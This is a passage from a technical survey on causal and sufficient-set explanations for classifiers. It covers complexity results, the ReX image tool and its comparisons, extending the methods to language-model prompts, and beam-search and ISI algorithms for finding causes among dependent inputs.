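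The modified definition is easy to check here because a contingency can't help a candidate qualify as a cause. With only AND and OR gates, repairing a component never makes anything else fail, so holding a gate at its actual value can only preserve failures that the repair would have removed. Suzy's throw needed a contingency because the equation for Billy's stone contains a NOT. A candidate with k members is a cause if repairing all of them prevents the failure and repairing all but one doesn't, whichever one is left out. If all three components of the fish lock have failed, repairing the electricity and the operator opens it and repairing either alone doesn't, so the pair is a cause.

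### Inputs that do not affect one another

An image classifier's input pixels don't affect one another, which removes much of the computation. By the theorem from Chockler and Halpern described earlier, a minimal sufficient set of independent inputs automatically meets the necessity clause (SC2), so no separate search for actual causes is needed.

In the counterexample for dependent variables, A copies B, C is 1 when A or B is 1, and all three are 1. Setting A to 1 guarantees C = 1, so A = 1 is a minimal sufficient set, and a method that checked only sufficiency would accept it. But changing A alone leaves C at 1, because B is still 1, while changing B also changes A and makes C 0. B = 1 is therefore a cause by itself, and A = 1 isn't part of any minimal cause.

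Independence also makes contingencies unnecessary, since holding an input at its actual value has no effect if no other input could have changed it. Chockler and colleagues use this for masked images. They start with every pixel masked, assume that the label is then different, and look for minimal sets of pixels that restore the original label when uncovered. One run of the model shows whether a given set restores the label, which leaves only minimality to check. They prove that deciding whether a set qualifies is co-NP-complete, compared with DP-complete for causes in general. For a single pixel, the decision takes polynomial time, while the corresponding general problem is NP-complete.

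The hardness proof turns any formula over n variables into a classifier of n-pixel images, where an uncovered pixel means that its variable is true. The classifier gives the original label when either the formula is true or every pixel is uncovered, but not both. The problem is then to decide whether the set of all the pixels is a minimal explanation.

If the formula is unsatisfiable, the label appears only when every pixel is uncovered, so the full set is minimal. If some assignment satisfies the formula and leaves a pixel masked, the uncovered pixels are enough to restore the label, so the full set is not minimal. With the formula "X₁ and not X₂", for instance, the first pixel is enough. If the satisfying assignment uncovers every pixel, both conditions hold and the full set doesn't restore the label. The full set is therefore a minimal explanation exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable,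 so a fast test for minimal explanations would also be a fast test for unsatisfiability.

The construction works because uncovering more pixels can remove the label. This happened when ResNet50 classified the photograph of a ladybird, so it can happen in real classifiers. If it never happened, one could check that an explanation is minimal by leaving out one pixel at a time, as with the fish lock.

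### Lowering δ, or accepting a larger set

Finding a small sufficient set means proposing a set and then checking it, and the cost of the check depends on what has to happen to the remaining inputs. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, give results for networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative sums and the sum itself otherwise:

| Remaining inputs | What checking one set involves | Finding a smallest set |
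|---|---|---|
| Take one fixed masking value | A single run | NP-complete |
| Take any value within a given range | Ruling out every counterexample | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Take random values, with the output kept with probability at least δ | Comparing a probability with a threshold | NPᴾᴾ-hard |

δ-sufficient sets are no easier to compute in the worst case than sets that meet the exact definition, because checking one requires counting counterexamples rather than finding a single one. Masking makes the check fast, but the search is still NP-complete.

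Accepting a larger set than necessary does not help either. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, for classifiers in general, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a δ-sufficient set within a factor d¹⁻ᵅ of the smallest, for d inputs and any α > 0, unless P = NP. The set of all d inputs is at most d times as large as the smallest, so no fast method can guarantee much better than that useless answer. Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove the same for sets that only have to preserve the prediction when the other inputs are masked.

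Allowing both a lower probability and a larger explanation does not make the problem easy either. Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, restates the result as the difficulty of telling two cases apart. With 10,000 inputs, for example, fixing ten preserves the output with probability 0.75 in one case, while in the other at least 9,990 must be fixed to preserve it with probability even 0.25. These numbers only illustrate the scale, because the theorem concerns growth as d increases.

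The proof again starts from a formula and replaces each variable with a long AND of new inputs, say 20. Fixing all 20 at 1 makes the AND true, while setting them at random makes it false except about once in a million draws. We can therefore imitate any assignment to the variables by fixing some inputs at 1. The proof then adds a second way for the circuit to output 1, a far longer AND of extra inputs. The task is to explain the circuit's output when every input is 1. If the formula is satisfiable, fixing a comparatively small set of inputs keeps the output at 1 almost always. Otherwise, the explanation must include nearly all the extra inputs. Any method that could reliably tell whether a small explanation exists or only a huge one would therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

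### Decision trees

Finding a smallest set is NP-hard at δ = 1 even for decision trees, which many people regard as needing no explanation. A decision tree tests one input at a time and follows a branch after each answer. The yes-or-no version of the problem is NP-complete for every δ strictly between 0 and 1. Checking a given set is easy, because the probability that it preserves the output is a sum over the tree's leaves. Kozachinskiy proved that the gap above also applies to trees, unless satisfiability can be solved in quasi-polynomial time, which is only slightly slower than polynomial.

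Lowering δ makes subset-minimal sets harder to find. At δ = 1, we can start with all the inputs and discard them one by one while the rest remain sufficient, which takes polynomial time. Below 1, this procedure can stop at a set that is only locally minimal, meaning that no single input can be removed without making the set insufficient. Subercaseaux and colleagues cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method finds subset-minimal sets for trees when δ < 1.

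Accepting a locally minimal set does help. Izza and colleagues show how to compute one in polynomial time for decision trees. On the data they tried, these sets were usually subset-minimal too, so settling for local minimality seems to sacrifice little.

### Why a small shift in δ helps with linear models

A linear model compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. Finding a smallest exactly sufficient set for it takes polynomial time. But for δ below 1, even computing the exact probability for one set is as hard as counting the assignments that satisfy a formula. Subercaseaux and colleagues avoid this by using the tolerance described earlier, which allows any probability threshold δ* within ε of δ.

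Their method first ranks the inputs. An input's score is the size of its weight, with a plus sign if its actual value favours the model's output over the opposite value, and a minus sign if it does the reverse. In the five-input model used earlier (weights 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1, threshold 5, input (1,0,0,1,1)), the scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1. If every free input is a fair coin toss, the best set of k inputs is always the k with the highest scores:

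| Inputs fixed | Probability of the same output |
|---|---|
| None | 1/4 |
| First | 1/2 |
| First and third | 7/8 |
| First, third and fourth | 1 |

The worst pair, the second and fifth inputs, has a probability of 1/8. The ranking leaves d + 1 candidate sets instead of 2ᵈ. The probability never falls as we go down the list, so binary search finds the first set that reaches the threshold after about log₂ d checks.

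Each check estimates a probability by sampling, which takes an enormous number of samples when the probability is very close to the threshold, such as 0.9500001 against 0.95. So before the search begins, the method draws the threshold δ* at random from the permitted interval. Let γ be the failure rate the user will accept. For any one set, the chance that δ* lands within εγ/log d of its probability is at most γ/log d. Over log d checks, the chance of such a near tie is therefore at most about γ. Without a near tie, a manageable number of samples gets every comparison right. The running time grows roughly in proportion to d/(ε²γ²).

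A polynomial-time algorithm can still need a lot of computation. Subercaseaux and colleagues say this is already true for 500 inputs with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, where their formula requires about 300 million samples per check. The ranking argument also fails when inputs have different probabilities of being 1, although every locally minimal set is still subset-minimal. A slight change in δ can multiply the size of the smallest set by nearly √d, so the set returned for δ* may be much larger or smaller than the smallest one for δ.

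Randomizing the threshold in the same way doesn't help with decision trees, for which Kozachinskiy's result still rules out any useful guarantee on size. A random threshold only removes the difficulty of comparing probabilities, which wasn't a problem for trees. The difficulty there is choosing the inputs, and there is no known ranking to choose them by.

### Explaining one prediction or the whole model

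All these results concern local explanations, which account for one output. A global δ-sufficient set instead preserves the output with probability at least δ, averaged over the model's inputs. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) proves that global explanations are much easier to compute than local ones. It also covers contrastive sets, which change the output with probability at least δ when their members take random values.

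The majority classifier with uniform inputs illustrates the difference. On the input (1,0,0) the output is 0. A random input gives 0 half the time when nothing is fixed, but only a quarter of the time when A is fixed at 1. Averaged over all eight inputs, the probability of the same output rises from 1/2 to 5/8 when A is fixed, to 3/4 when B is fixed as well, and to 1 when all three are fixed. Knowing more about an input can mislead in a particular case but not on average, so the global probability never falls as the set grows. Discarding inputs one at a time therefore always ends at a subset-minimal set.

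| Model and input distribution | Set wanted | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, independent inputs | Subset-minimal, sufficient | Not in polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Neural network or tree ensemble, distribution taken from a dataset | Subset-minimal, sufficient or contrastive | Not in polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| The same, with independent inputs | Smallest contrastive | No bounded approximation | Within a factor that grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size |
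| The same, with independent inputs | Smallest sufficient | No bounded approximation | Within a constant factor for a fixed dataset |

The negative entries assume P ≠ NP, and those in the last two rows hold even for a dataset with one member. The positive entries are surprisingly general, but they concern global explanations. A global set may well include A, even though A's value on (1,0,0) made the actual output less likely. A global explanation is therefore of limited use to the patient who wants to know whether their own smoking caused their cancer.

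### Checking a set and finding one

For a local explanation of a large network, checking a proposed set is easy if a small error is acceptable. Draw M random inputs that agree with the original on the chosen set, run the network on each, and record the share that keep the output. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of averages, this share is within t of the true probability with confidence 1 − γ if

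M ≥ ln(2/γ) / (2t²).

For t = 0.05 and 95% confidence, M is 738. The formula doesn't include the number of inputs or weights, so 738 runs are enough for a network of any size, though each run takes longer on a larger network. Checking is PP-hard because of near ties, which no longer have to be resolved once the answer may be off by 0.05.

But sampling can't establish exact sufficiency, because a set that fails on one input in a million will pass 738 random tests more than 99.9% of the time. The confidence level also holds only for a set chosen before the test. An analyst who tries 1,000 sets and reports the best needs about 2,120 samples for each set to be 95% confident that every estimate is within 0.05 of the true value.

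Finding the set still takes the most computation. With 20 inputs there are about a million candidate sets, and testing them all to this standard takes about 3,500 samples per set, or 3.7 billion runs in total. Each further input adds about 139 samples per set and doubles the number of sets. A 224-by-224 image would need about seven million samples per set, which is burdensome but possible, but it has too many candidate sets for any computer to list.

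These results don't prove that explanations are hard to find for the networks people train in practice. A hardness theorem shows that no fast method works on every network, and the networks in these proofs encode logical formulas. Trained networks might have structure that makes explanations easier to find, for example if the pixels that decide an image's classification lie close together. Bassan, Eliav and Gur note that their limits don't directly apply to the running time of heuristics, but that many heuristics still scale badly or need strong assumptions. The ReX algorithm for images is fast because it doesn't guarantee a minimal set, and exact branch-and-bound searches can finish quickly when they rule out most candidates early.

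The theorems imply that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time tool can guarantee a nearly smallest explanation for every network. When such a tool returns 2,000 pixels, the user can roughly estimate their reliability with 738 runs of the network, but usually can't tell whether 20 pixels would have been enough.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur propose to avoid the search by training the network to output a small sufficient set along with each prediction. The training penalises large sets and sets that fail to preserve the prediction. Producing an explanation then takes much less computation, but the method doesn't guarantee that the sets are sufficient or as small as possible. It also doesn't help explain a network that is already in use.

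## Finding the parts of an image that suffice for its classification

Explaining a classification by a network that is already in use requires a search, and an image has too many sets of pixels to test them all. ReX, an open-source tool from Chockler and colleagues, tests large regions of the image first and then splits only the promising ones. It relies on the labels that the classifier gives to altered images, so it does not need access to the network's weights.

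ReX looks for a minimal set of pixels that produces the original label when the rest of the image is masked. Checking minimality is co-NP-complete, so ReX guarantees only that the pixels it returns produce the label when the other pixels are set to the chosen masking value. Some of the returned pixels may be unnecessary.

### From four rectangles to a few pixels

ReX scores every pixel and then uses the scores to assemble an explanation. The score, which Chockler and colleagues call sufficient responsibility, is 1/k for a pixel whose smallest explanation has k pixels, and 0 for a pixel that belongs to no explanation. For the majority classifier on (1,1,1), with 0 as the masking value, every input scores 1/2. Exact scores for an image would require the full search, so ReX approximates them:

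1. Cut the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Run the classifier on every combination of visible rectangles. Fifteen combinations show at least one rectangle, and one of these is the original image, so 14 runs are enough.
3. Score the rectangles as if each were a single pixel.
4. Cut the rectangles that matter into four again and repeat, until a piece has fewer than 10 pixels or all four pieces have the same score.
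5. Divide the score of each final piece evenly among its pixels.
6. Do all of this for 20 random starting partitions and average the results.
7. Starting from a fully masked image, uncover pixels from the highest score to the lowest, and stop when the original label returns.

If two rectangles produce the label only when both are visible, masking one while splitting the other would lose the label. In step 4, ReX therefore keeps one fully visible while it splits the other, then swaps their roles. To save time, the default settings follow only the smallest combination that kept the label.

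Step 6 repeats the procedure because a partition can split the decisive object. If the object is in the middle of the picture and the first partition divides the picture into quarters, all four may score the same, and ReX has to start again with another partition. In one of the paper's examples, a person stands in front of the middle of a bus. The scores are crude after one partition, but with more partitions they form two peaks, one on each side of the person. The rear tyre is enough for the label "bus", but the front tyre is enough only with a small piece of the rear one.

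The method assumes that important pixels lie inside important rectangles. It could lose a very important pixel at an early cut if the surrounding pixels were unimportant. Chockler and colleagues accept that this can happen, especially in images altered to fool the classifier, but report that they do not encounter it in practice.

### Two quarters that are needed together

The published pseudocode for step 3 doesn't seem to match the definition of the score. Suppose the classifier gives the right label exactly when both left-hand quarters of the image are visible. The smallest explanation is then those two quarters, so the definition gives each left-hand quarter a score of 1/2 and each right-hand quarter a score of 0.

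To score a quarter, the pseudocode instead takes the version of the image with the fewest masked quarters that keeps the label but would lose it if that quarter were masked too. If that version has k masked quarters, the score is 1/(k + 1). Here, masking either left-hand quarter of the original image loses the label, so k = 0 and both quarters score 1. Excluding the original image from the search doesn't help, because a quarter that is sufficient by itself would then score 1/2 instead of 1.

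Both scores count how many regions have to change together. The definition starts from a fully masked image and counts the regions to uncover, while the pseudocode starts from the full photograph and counts the regions to mask. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) uses the second kind of count as its definition of responsibility. The two can rank regions differently:

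| The label appears when these quarters are visible | Score by the definition | Score by the pseudocode |
|---|---|---|
| Top left and bottom left | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Top left or bottom left | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Top left, or both top right and bottom left | Top left 1, the other two 1/2 | 1/2 for all three |

This is probably a mistake in the printed algorithm. The paper's prose gives 0.5 to each of two quarters that are needed together, and *You Only Explain Once* (2023), which describes an earlier version of ReX, gives 1/5 to each of five such parts. The discrepancy would still affect anyone writing a new implementation from the pseudocode. In the last row, the top-left quarter is the smallest explanation, but only the definition ranks it first.

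### How many times the classifier has to run

Chockler and colleagues prove that the number of runs is O(2ˢnN), where s is the number of parts in each cut, n the number of pixels and N the number of starting partitions. The bound follows from counting cuts. Each cut needs at most 2ˢ runs and replaces one region with s, so it adds s − 1 regions. A partition starts as one region and can't end with more than n, so it involves at most (n − 1)/(s − 1) cuts, which is less than n. Scoring N partitions therefore takes fewer than 2ˢnN runs, and uncovering the pixels one at a time adds at most n more.

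For a 224-by-224 image with the default settings, 2ˢnN is about 16 million. The real number should be far smaller. If every cut were even and one quarter were always enough, seven cuts would bring the pieces below 10 pixels, and 20 partitions would take 7 × 14 × 20 = 1,960 runs. (The derivation assumes that ReX splits regions that don't overlap, as the prose describes. The pseudocode loops over combinations of regions, which do overlap, and the bound wouldn't cover that.)

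### ReX against other tools

Chockler and colleagues tested ReX on two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and ConvNext-Large, and on a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They used three public image collections (ImageNet, VOC2012 and ECSSD) and a "Photobombing" set, made by placing black patches on ImageNet photographs without changing the label.

The eight rival tools all rank pixels, in different ways. Grad-CAM uses gradients from a late layer of the network. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the image, and RISE averages over random masks. KernelShap estimates Shapley values, a way of dividing credit that comes from game theory. The others were GradientShap, Integrated Gradients, NoiseTunnel and, for ResNet50 only, LRP. On ImageNet, the average explanation covered this much of the image:

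| Tool | ResNet50 | ConvNext | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 2.9% | 16.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 3.4% | 62.8% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 4.9% | 22.5% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 6.2% | 33.6% |
| KernelShap | 66.9% | 43.6% | 54.8% |

ReX had the smallest average on every dataset and model. The other tools do not produce a minimal set of pixels, so Chockler and colleagues applied ReX's step 7 to each tool's ranking. This is a reasonable way to compare rankings, but it tests the other tools on a task that only ReX was designed for. A map that marks the right area coarsely will do badly when pixels are uncovered one by one.

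ReX took about 4 seconds to score an image and 6 seconds in total. Grad-CAM scored an image almost instantly, but extracting an explanation from its noisier ranking brought the total to about 4 seconds. LIME took about as long as ReX to score an image, and RISE took about 10 seconds.

ReX loses on some other measures. The insertion score is higher the faster the classifier's confidence rises as pixels are uncovered in ranked order. ReX scores best with ResNet50, but LIME beats it with ViT on all four datasets (0.73 against 0.69 on ImageNet). On ECSSD, where people have outlined the main object, on average 62% of a ReX explanation for ResNet50 lies inside the outline, compared with 67% for Grad-CAM and 65% for LIME.

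ReX does much worse on the deletion score, which masks pixels in ranked order and rewards a fast fall in confidence. On ImageNet with ResNet50 it scores 0.34, while GradientShap scores 0.10 (lower is better). Chockler and colleagues reply that deletion is a poor measure of an explanation when an image contains several. In their example, a starfish has four separate sufficient regions, and confidence stays high until all four are masked. This seems right, but a user might also want to know whether the top-ranked pixels are necessary. Deletion roughly measures that, while ReX ranks pixels by what is sufficient.

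### How far the explanations are from the smallest

Chockler and colleagues describe ReX's explanations as very close to minimal on real images, citing their small size, but none of these measurements compares an explanation with the true minimum. An explanation that covers 3.3% of an image has about 1,670 pixels. Even if it is smaller than every competing tool's explanation, one with 100 pixels might exist.

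Step 7 can also leave unnecessary pixels in the set, because it never removes any. Suppose the ranking is A, B, C and only B and C are needed for the label. ReX uncovers A first, then B, then C, and returns all three. Masking each pixel of a finished explanation in turn would be an easy test for this, and would take about 1,670 more runs for a typical image. The test would show how many pixels could be dropped individually, though it wouldn't find the smallest explanation.

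*On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch* (2020) studies a global minimum, but only among patches of an image. The minimal patches were small and usually unrecognisable to people, and shrinking them slightly caused a sharp loss of recognition. The minimum over arbitrary sets of pixels could be smaller, so the minimum over patches can't replace it.

### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

To cover necessity as well, Kelly and Chockler define several further kinds of explanation, all of them minimal:

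- A necessary explanation is a set of pixels whose masking changes the label when the rest of the photograph stays visible.
- A complete explanation is both sufficient and necessary.
- A δ-complete explanation is complete and also gives the label with at least a share δ of the original confidence.
- A 1-complete explanation is complete and gives exactly the original confidence.

Their algorithm goes down ReX's ranking of pixels, uncovering each pixel in a masked image and masking the same pixel in the photograph. It stops when the model gives the first image the original label with enough confidence and no longer gives that label to the second. To reach 1-completeness, it then adds "adjustment pixels" until the confidence matches the original to four decimal places. It adds pixels with low responsibility if the confidence is too high, and pixels with high responsibility if it is too low.

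One of their examples is a photograph of a washbasin, which ResNet50 labels correctly with confidence 0.6. A very small sufficient set gives the same label with confidence 0.04. The δ-complete set has confidence 0.757, higher than for the whole photograph, and masking that set changes the label to "toilet seat". The algorithm had to uncover 82% of the image to bring the confidence back down to 0.6.

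Averaged over three classifiers and three datasets, sufficient sets from ReX covered about 4% of the image and 1-complete sets about 53%. With rankings from LIME and Grad-CAM, the 1-complete sets were similar in size (54% and 59%), although LIME's sufficient sets were over three times as large as ReX's. So a small part of the image is often enough for the label, while the confidence depends on much more of it. The 53% probably overestimates how much the confidence requires, since a greedy search for a match to four decimals can easily overshoot the target and continue. Even so, a doctor who acts on a classifier's confidence as well as its label shouldn't treat the 4% as the whole explanation.

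Masking a complete explanation can also show what the classifier recognises from the rest of the image. Masking the muzzle of a colobus monkey changed the label to "guenon", another monkey. The classifier apparently used the muzzle to tell the two species apart and could recognise a monkey from the rest of the picture.

### When more pixels change the label

In Kelly and Chockler's example, uncovering 10 or 20 more pixels (the paper gives both numbers) changed the label from ladybird to newt. If uncovering pixels never removed a label, ReX could find the stopping point in its ranking by binary search, with about 16 runs for 50,176 pixels. But labels can disappear and return, and a search that skips ahead might miss the first sufficient set, so ReX has to check after every pixel.

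Kelly and Chockler prove that causal explanations are equivalent to logic-based (abductive) ones, which are exact sufficient sets, when the set of contexts K contains every possible input. ReX tests only one context, and the ladybird example shows that a set can pass that test and still fail to preserve the label under another partial masking of the same photograph. The logical guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the sets ReX returns.

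A sufficient set and a necessary set can even have no pixels in common. Masking everything in the ladybird photograph except the sufficient pixels and the few extra ones changes the label to "newt", so the masked pixels must include a necessary set. That set shares no pixels with the sufficient set, which was never masked. This could not happen if sufficiency were exact over all contexts.

### Several explanations of one image

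An image can have many explanations, and the first one found may be the least interesting. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) extends ReX to look for several. Its tool, MultEX, places a circular "searchlight" at random on the map of responsibility scores and shows the classifier only the pixels inside it. If the label doesn't appear, the circle grows, and after a few failures it moves towards an area with higher scores. Once the label appears, ReX's greedy step trims the circle to a smaller set of pixels. MultEX then selects explanations that overlap by no more than the user allows.

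It found at least two non-overlapping explanations for 92% of 3,923 ImageNet photographs classified by ResNet50. When each explanation had to reach 90% of the original confidence, the figure fell to 48%. Many of the extra explanations therefore give the right label with much less confidence than the full picture does.

The extra explanations can still expose mistakes. ResNet50 labels one photograph of a tennis player "racket". Two of the explanations contain part of the racket, with a confidence of about 0.23, and a third contains part of the player's shorts, with a confidence of 0.25. Someone who saw only one of the first two would conclude that the classifier had learned to recognise rackets.

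### Formulas with known answers

Exact responsibility can be computed for small logical formulas, so the error of an approximation can be measured. In *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) generated random formulas with 3 to 10 variables and trained a small neural network to reproduce each one perfectly. They compared the scores from several tools with the exact ones. Instead of ReX, they tested B-ReX, a version for tabular data that groups the variables using the scores found so far rather than splitting them at random.

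The exact scores are of the second kind described above and start from the actual input. A variable scores 1/(k + 1) if changing it alters the output only once k others have changed. For "A or B", each variable scores 1/2 when both are true and 1 when both are false. For formulas that use each variable once, two passes are enough to compute the scores. The first works up from the variables and counts how many must change to flip each part of the formula. The second works back down and turns the counts into scores. For other formulas, Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues went through the whole truth table.

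The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, which is 0 when the scores match exactly:

| Method | AND and OR only, 3 variables | AND and OR only, 10 variables | With NOT and XOR, 3 variables | With NOT and XOR, 10 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.021 | 0.072 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.047 | 0.075 | 0.071 | 0.105 |
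| Shapley values | 0.094 | 0.175 | 0.139 | 0.269 |
| KernelShap | 0.127 | 0.206 | 0.160 | 0.303 |

B-ReX comes closest to the exact responsibility scores throughout, but it was also the only one of these methods built to estimate responsibility. Shapley values divide credit by a different rule, so even exact Shapley values would differ from these scores. B-ReX also usually does best on an older test, which checks only whether the top-ranked variables are the relevant ones. It loses on a formula that joins two XORs with an AND, where it is right 64% of the time and a simple gradient method is right 77% of the time.

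These results are encouraging for ReX but are only weak evidence about photographs. B-ReX's divergence grew more than threefold between 3 and 10 variables, and an image has 50,176 pixels. The benchmark also tests only the scores, not the explanations that step 7 would extract from them, so it doesn't measure how far those explanations are from the smallest one, even where someone could compute that distance.

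Another advantage of formulas is that a single masked test can prove exact sufficiency, which is impossible for images whatever colour masks the pixels. B-ReX masks a variable by marking it "unassigned" and uses three-valued logic, in which "false and unassigned" is false but "true and unassigned" is unassigned. If a formula is still true with some variables unassigned, it is true whatever values they take.

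### What to put in place of a masked pixel

By default, ReX masks pixels by setting them to 0 after rescaling the image for the classifier, so masked pixels are not necessarily black. The choice of masking value matters because, as *Learning to Explain* (2023) points out, blackening has no effect on pixels that are already black. The paper suggests blurring as an alternative for images.

A more general objection is that the classifier was not trained on photographs that are 97% blank, so its output on them may reveal little about how it handles ordinary ones. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, accept that virtually every image ReX creates is unlike the training data, but reply that classifiers still label these images sensibly and that the explanations almost always lie inside or overlap the object a person would outline. Chockler and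 colleagues, in defending the independence of pixels, call a partly covered photograph a perfectly valid image.

Neither point settles the question if the aim is to explain the original photograph. Overlap with the object is a weak test, and an ordinary obstruction leaves most of the scene visible.

 

Kelly and colleagues ran ReX on 15 classifiers and found that the average explanation covered between 5% of the image, for one ConvNext model, and 25%, for Inception-ResNet V2. They suggest that very small explanations may be a sign of overfitting, and that large ones may show that a model handles masked images badly. If the second suggestion is right, part of the gap between ResNet50 (3.3%) and ViT (16.9%) could come from how each network responds to blank surroundings rather than from how much of the object it uses. Comparing tools on one classifier is safer because the masking is the same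 for every tool.

Some independent evidence suggests that tiny sets reflect something real about classifiers. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) reports that networks classify images from CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, very accurately from 5% of the pixels. People classified only 19.2% of such images correctly, against roughly 94% of full ones. So an explanation that looks like meaningless specks to a person doesn't necessarily mean the search failed. But the network may not rely on those specks when the rest of the image is visible.

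The claim that a set of pixels suffices for a classification is better supported if the set keeps the label on many backgrounds than if it was tested only on a blank one. Kelly and Chockler's definitions allow for tests on many backgrounds, but their experiments always set the background pixels to 0.

### From pixels to words

ReX itself has not been extended to text. Its documentation lists images, numerical arrays and medical scans as inputs, with an option for spectral data, and *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) describes ReX's use of responsibility as specific to image classification. The method is hard to transfer to text for two reasons. Cutting an image into rectangles works because related pixels tend to be close together, whereas a word at the start of a prompt can change the meaning of one at the end. Language models also usually produce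 a passage instead of a label, so someone has to decide when two outputs count as the same.

Related methods do search over words. *JoPA* (2024) looks for the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a prompt that jointly affect a language model's answer, and tests them by masking. In one example, the prompt contains both "publish" and "publishing", and masking either one alone barely changes the answer. This is the "top left or bottom left" case again, and a method that masked one word at a time would miss the words' joint effect.

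Deleting words also produces broken sentences, the textual equivalent of a mostly blank photograph. *LIME-LLM* (2026) instead has a language model fill the gaps with fluent text. Its explanations scored 34–135% higher than standard LIME's on ROC-AUC, a measure of how well a ranking separates relevant words from the rest. However, the replacement words have meanings of their own, so the result depends on what the language model writes.

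*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) applies both tests to the reasons that language models give for their own decisions. The model names its top three factors from a fixed list. To measure necessity, the experimenters change one factor and record how often the output changes. To measure sufficiency, they keep that factor, remove the other changeable information and record how often the output stays the same. These tests take few runs because they check only single factors that the model has already named. Finding the smallest sufficient set of words in a long prompt would still require a search like ReX's and a reliable way to mask a word.

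## Finding causes when the inputs affect one another

ReX can cover one part of a photograph without changing the rest. But on a loan application, income affects spending and cashflow, so a method that changes only income may test the network on an applicant who could not exist. Accounting for these effects requires a causal model of the inputs as well as the network.

### The causes of a "high risk" label

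Strobel and colleagues give the example of a bank whose network computes a risk score from five yes-or-no features and labels an applicant "high risk" if the score is at least 0.5. The features have these equations, where the U's are background factors and ⊕ means that exactly one of the two sides is 1:

- High income: X₁ = U₁
- Negative cashflow: X₂ = (X₃ and not X₁) ⊕ U₂
- High expenses: X₃ = X₁ ⊕ U₃
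- Unsecured exposure: X₄ = (X₂ and not X₅) ⊕ U₄
- Guarantor: X₅ = U₅

Take an applicant with U₁ = 0 and the other four factors equal to 1. She has a low income, high expenses, unsecured exposure and a guarantor, but no negative cashflow, and the network labels her "high risk". The actual causes of the label depend on whether we use the equations:

| Treatment of the features | Actual causes |
|---|---|
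| Independent | Income and expenses; income and exposure; expenses and exposure |
| Linked by the equations | Income; expenses and exposure |

If we raise her income and hold everything else fixed, she stays "high risk". But under the equations, raising her income also changes her expenses, since X₃ = 1 ⊕ 1 = 0, and the score then falls below 0.5. Income is therefore a cause by itself, and the two pairs that include it are not minimal. Treating the features as independent misses this shortest explanation and gives the two pairs instead.

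### Keeping only the promising interventions

With n binary variables, an exhaustive search tries about 3ⁿ combinations. Reyd and colleagues reduce this number with beam search, which keeps only the b most promising interventions at each step. The user has to supply a way of running the model under any intervention, and a heuristic that scores how close an intervention comes to changing the outcome. The search works as follows:

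1. Change each variable by itself.
2. If an intervention changes the outcome, record the changed variables as a cause and don't extend it.
3. Keep the b best-scoring interventions among the rest.
4. Extend each of these by one more variable, which is either changed or held at its actual value. Skip any extension whose changed variables include a known cause.
5. Go back to step 2, until no variables remain or the search reaches a step limit.

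In the Suzy and Billy example, suppose b is 3 and the heuristic ranks interventions higher when they leave fewer variables equal to 1. No single change keeps the bottle from shattering. The search drops the intervention that makes Billy's stone hit, keeps the other three, and goes through 18 extensions of them. Two of these show that Suzy's throw and Suzy's hit are causes, each with Billy's miss as the contingency.

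Each step runs the model at most b times the number of variables times the number of values per variable, so the number of runs is polynomial for a fixed b. But the search can miss a cause made of several changes that each appear useless alone. It may then report a larger set that contains the missed cause, without detecting that the larger set isn't minimal.

The choice of heuristic matters a lot, and Reyd and colleagues have no general method for designing one. They tried several on a model of attackers stealing a computer's master key. Preferring interventions that leave most variables at their actual values did worse than scoring interventions at random. Interventions that change few variables make good explanations, but they are usually far from changing the outcome.

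Reyd and colleagues also ran the search on 300 random models with 5 to 10 variables, using an uninformative heuristic. A beam of 4 found exactly the right set of causes in 59% of the models, with about a tenth of the runs that an unlimited beam needed. A beam of 256 succeeded in 83% but typically used about as many runs as the unlimited beam, which is always right, so a wide beam seems to have little benefit on models this small.

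### Working backwards from the outcome

A faster variant, ISI, uses the causal graph, which records the direct effects between variables. It first looks for causes among the variables that directly affect the outcome, then traces each cause it finds back to its own causes. The bottle shatters if either stone hits, so ISI starts with the two hits. The only way to keep the bottle intact is to change Suzy's hit to a miss while holding Billy's miss in place. ISI then replaces Suzy's hit with her throw, still holding Billy's miss, and finds that the throw is also a cause. This takes 4 runs of the model, compared with 33 for beam search with no limit on b.

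Reyd and colleagues prove that this decomposition misses no causes if ISI searches each subproblem in full, works backwards from every intervention that changes the outcome (not only the minimal ones), and discards non-minimal sets at the end. The decomposition can save a lot of computation. With ten attackers, the master-key model has 113 variables, counted from its equations, and ISI found all the causes in about 1.2 seconds. But this model suits ISI because its causes stay small as the number of attackers grows. In general, the number of subproblems can grow exponentially with the size of the largest cause. When every cause is a single variable, beam search tends to need fewer runs than ISI.

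ISI can also use beam search inside the subproblems or limit how far back it goes, but then the guarantee no longer holds. In the setting that takes the least computation, ISI fills in the variables that the beam didn't reach without checking the result, so it can return a set that doesn't change the outcome.

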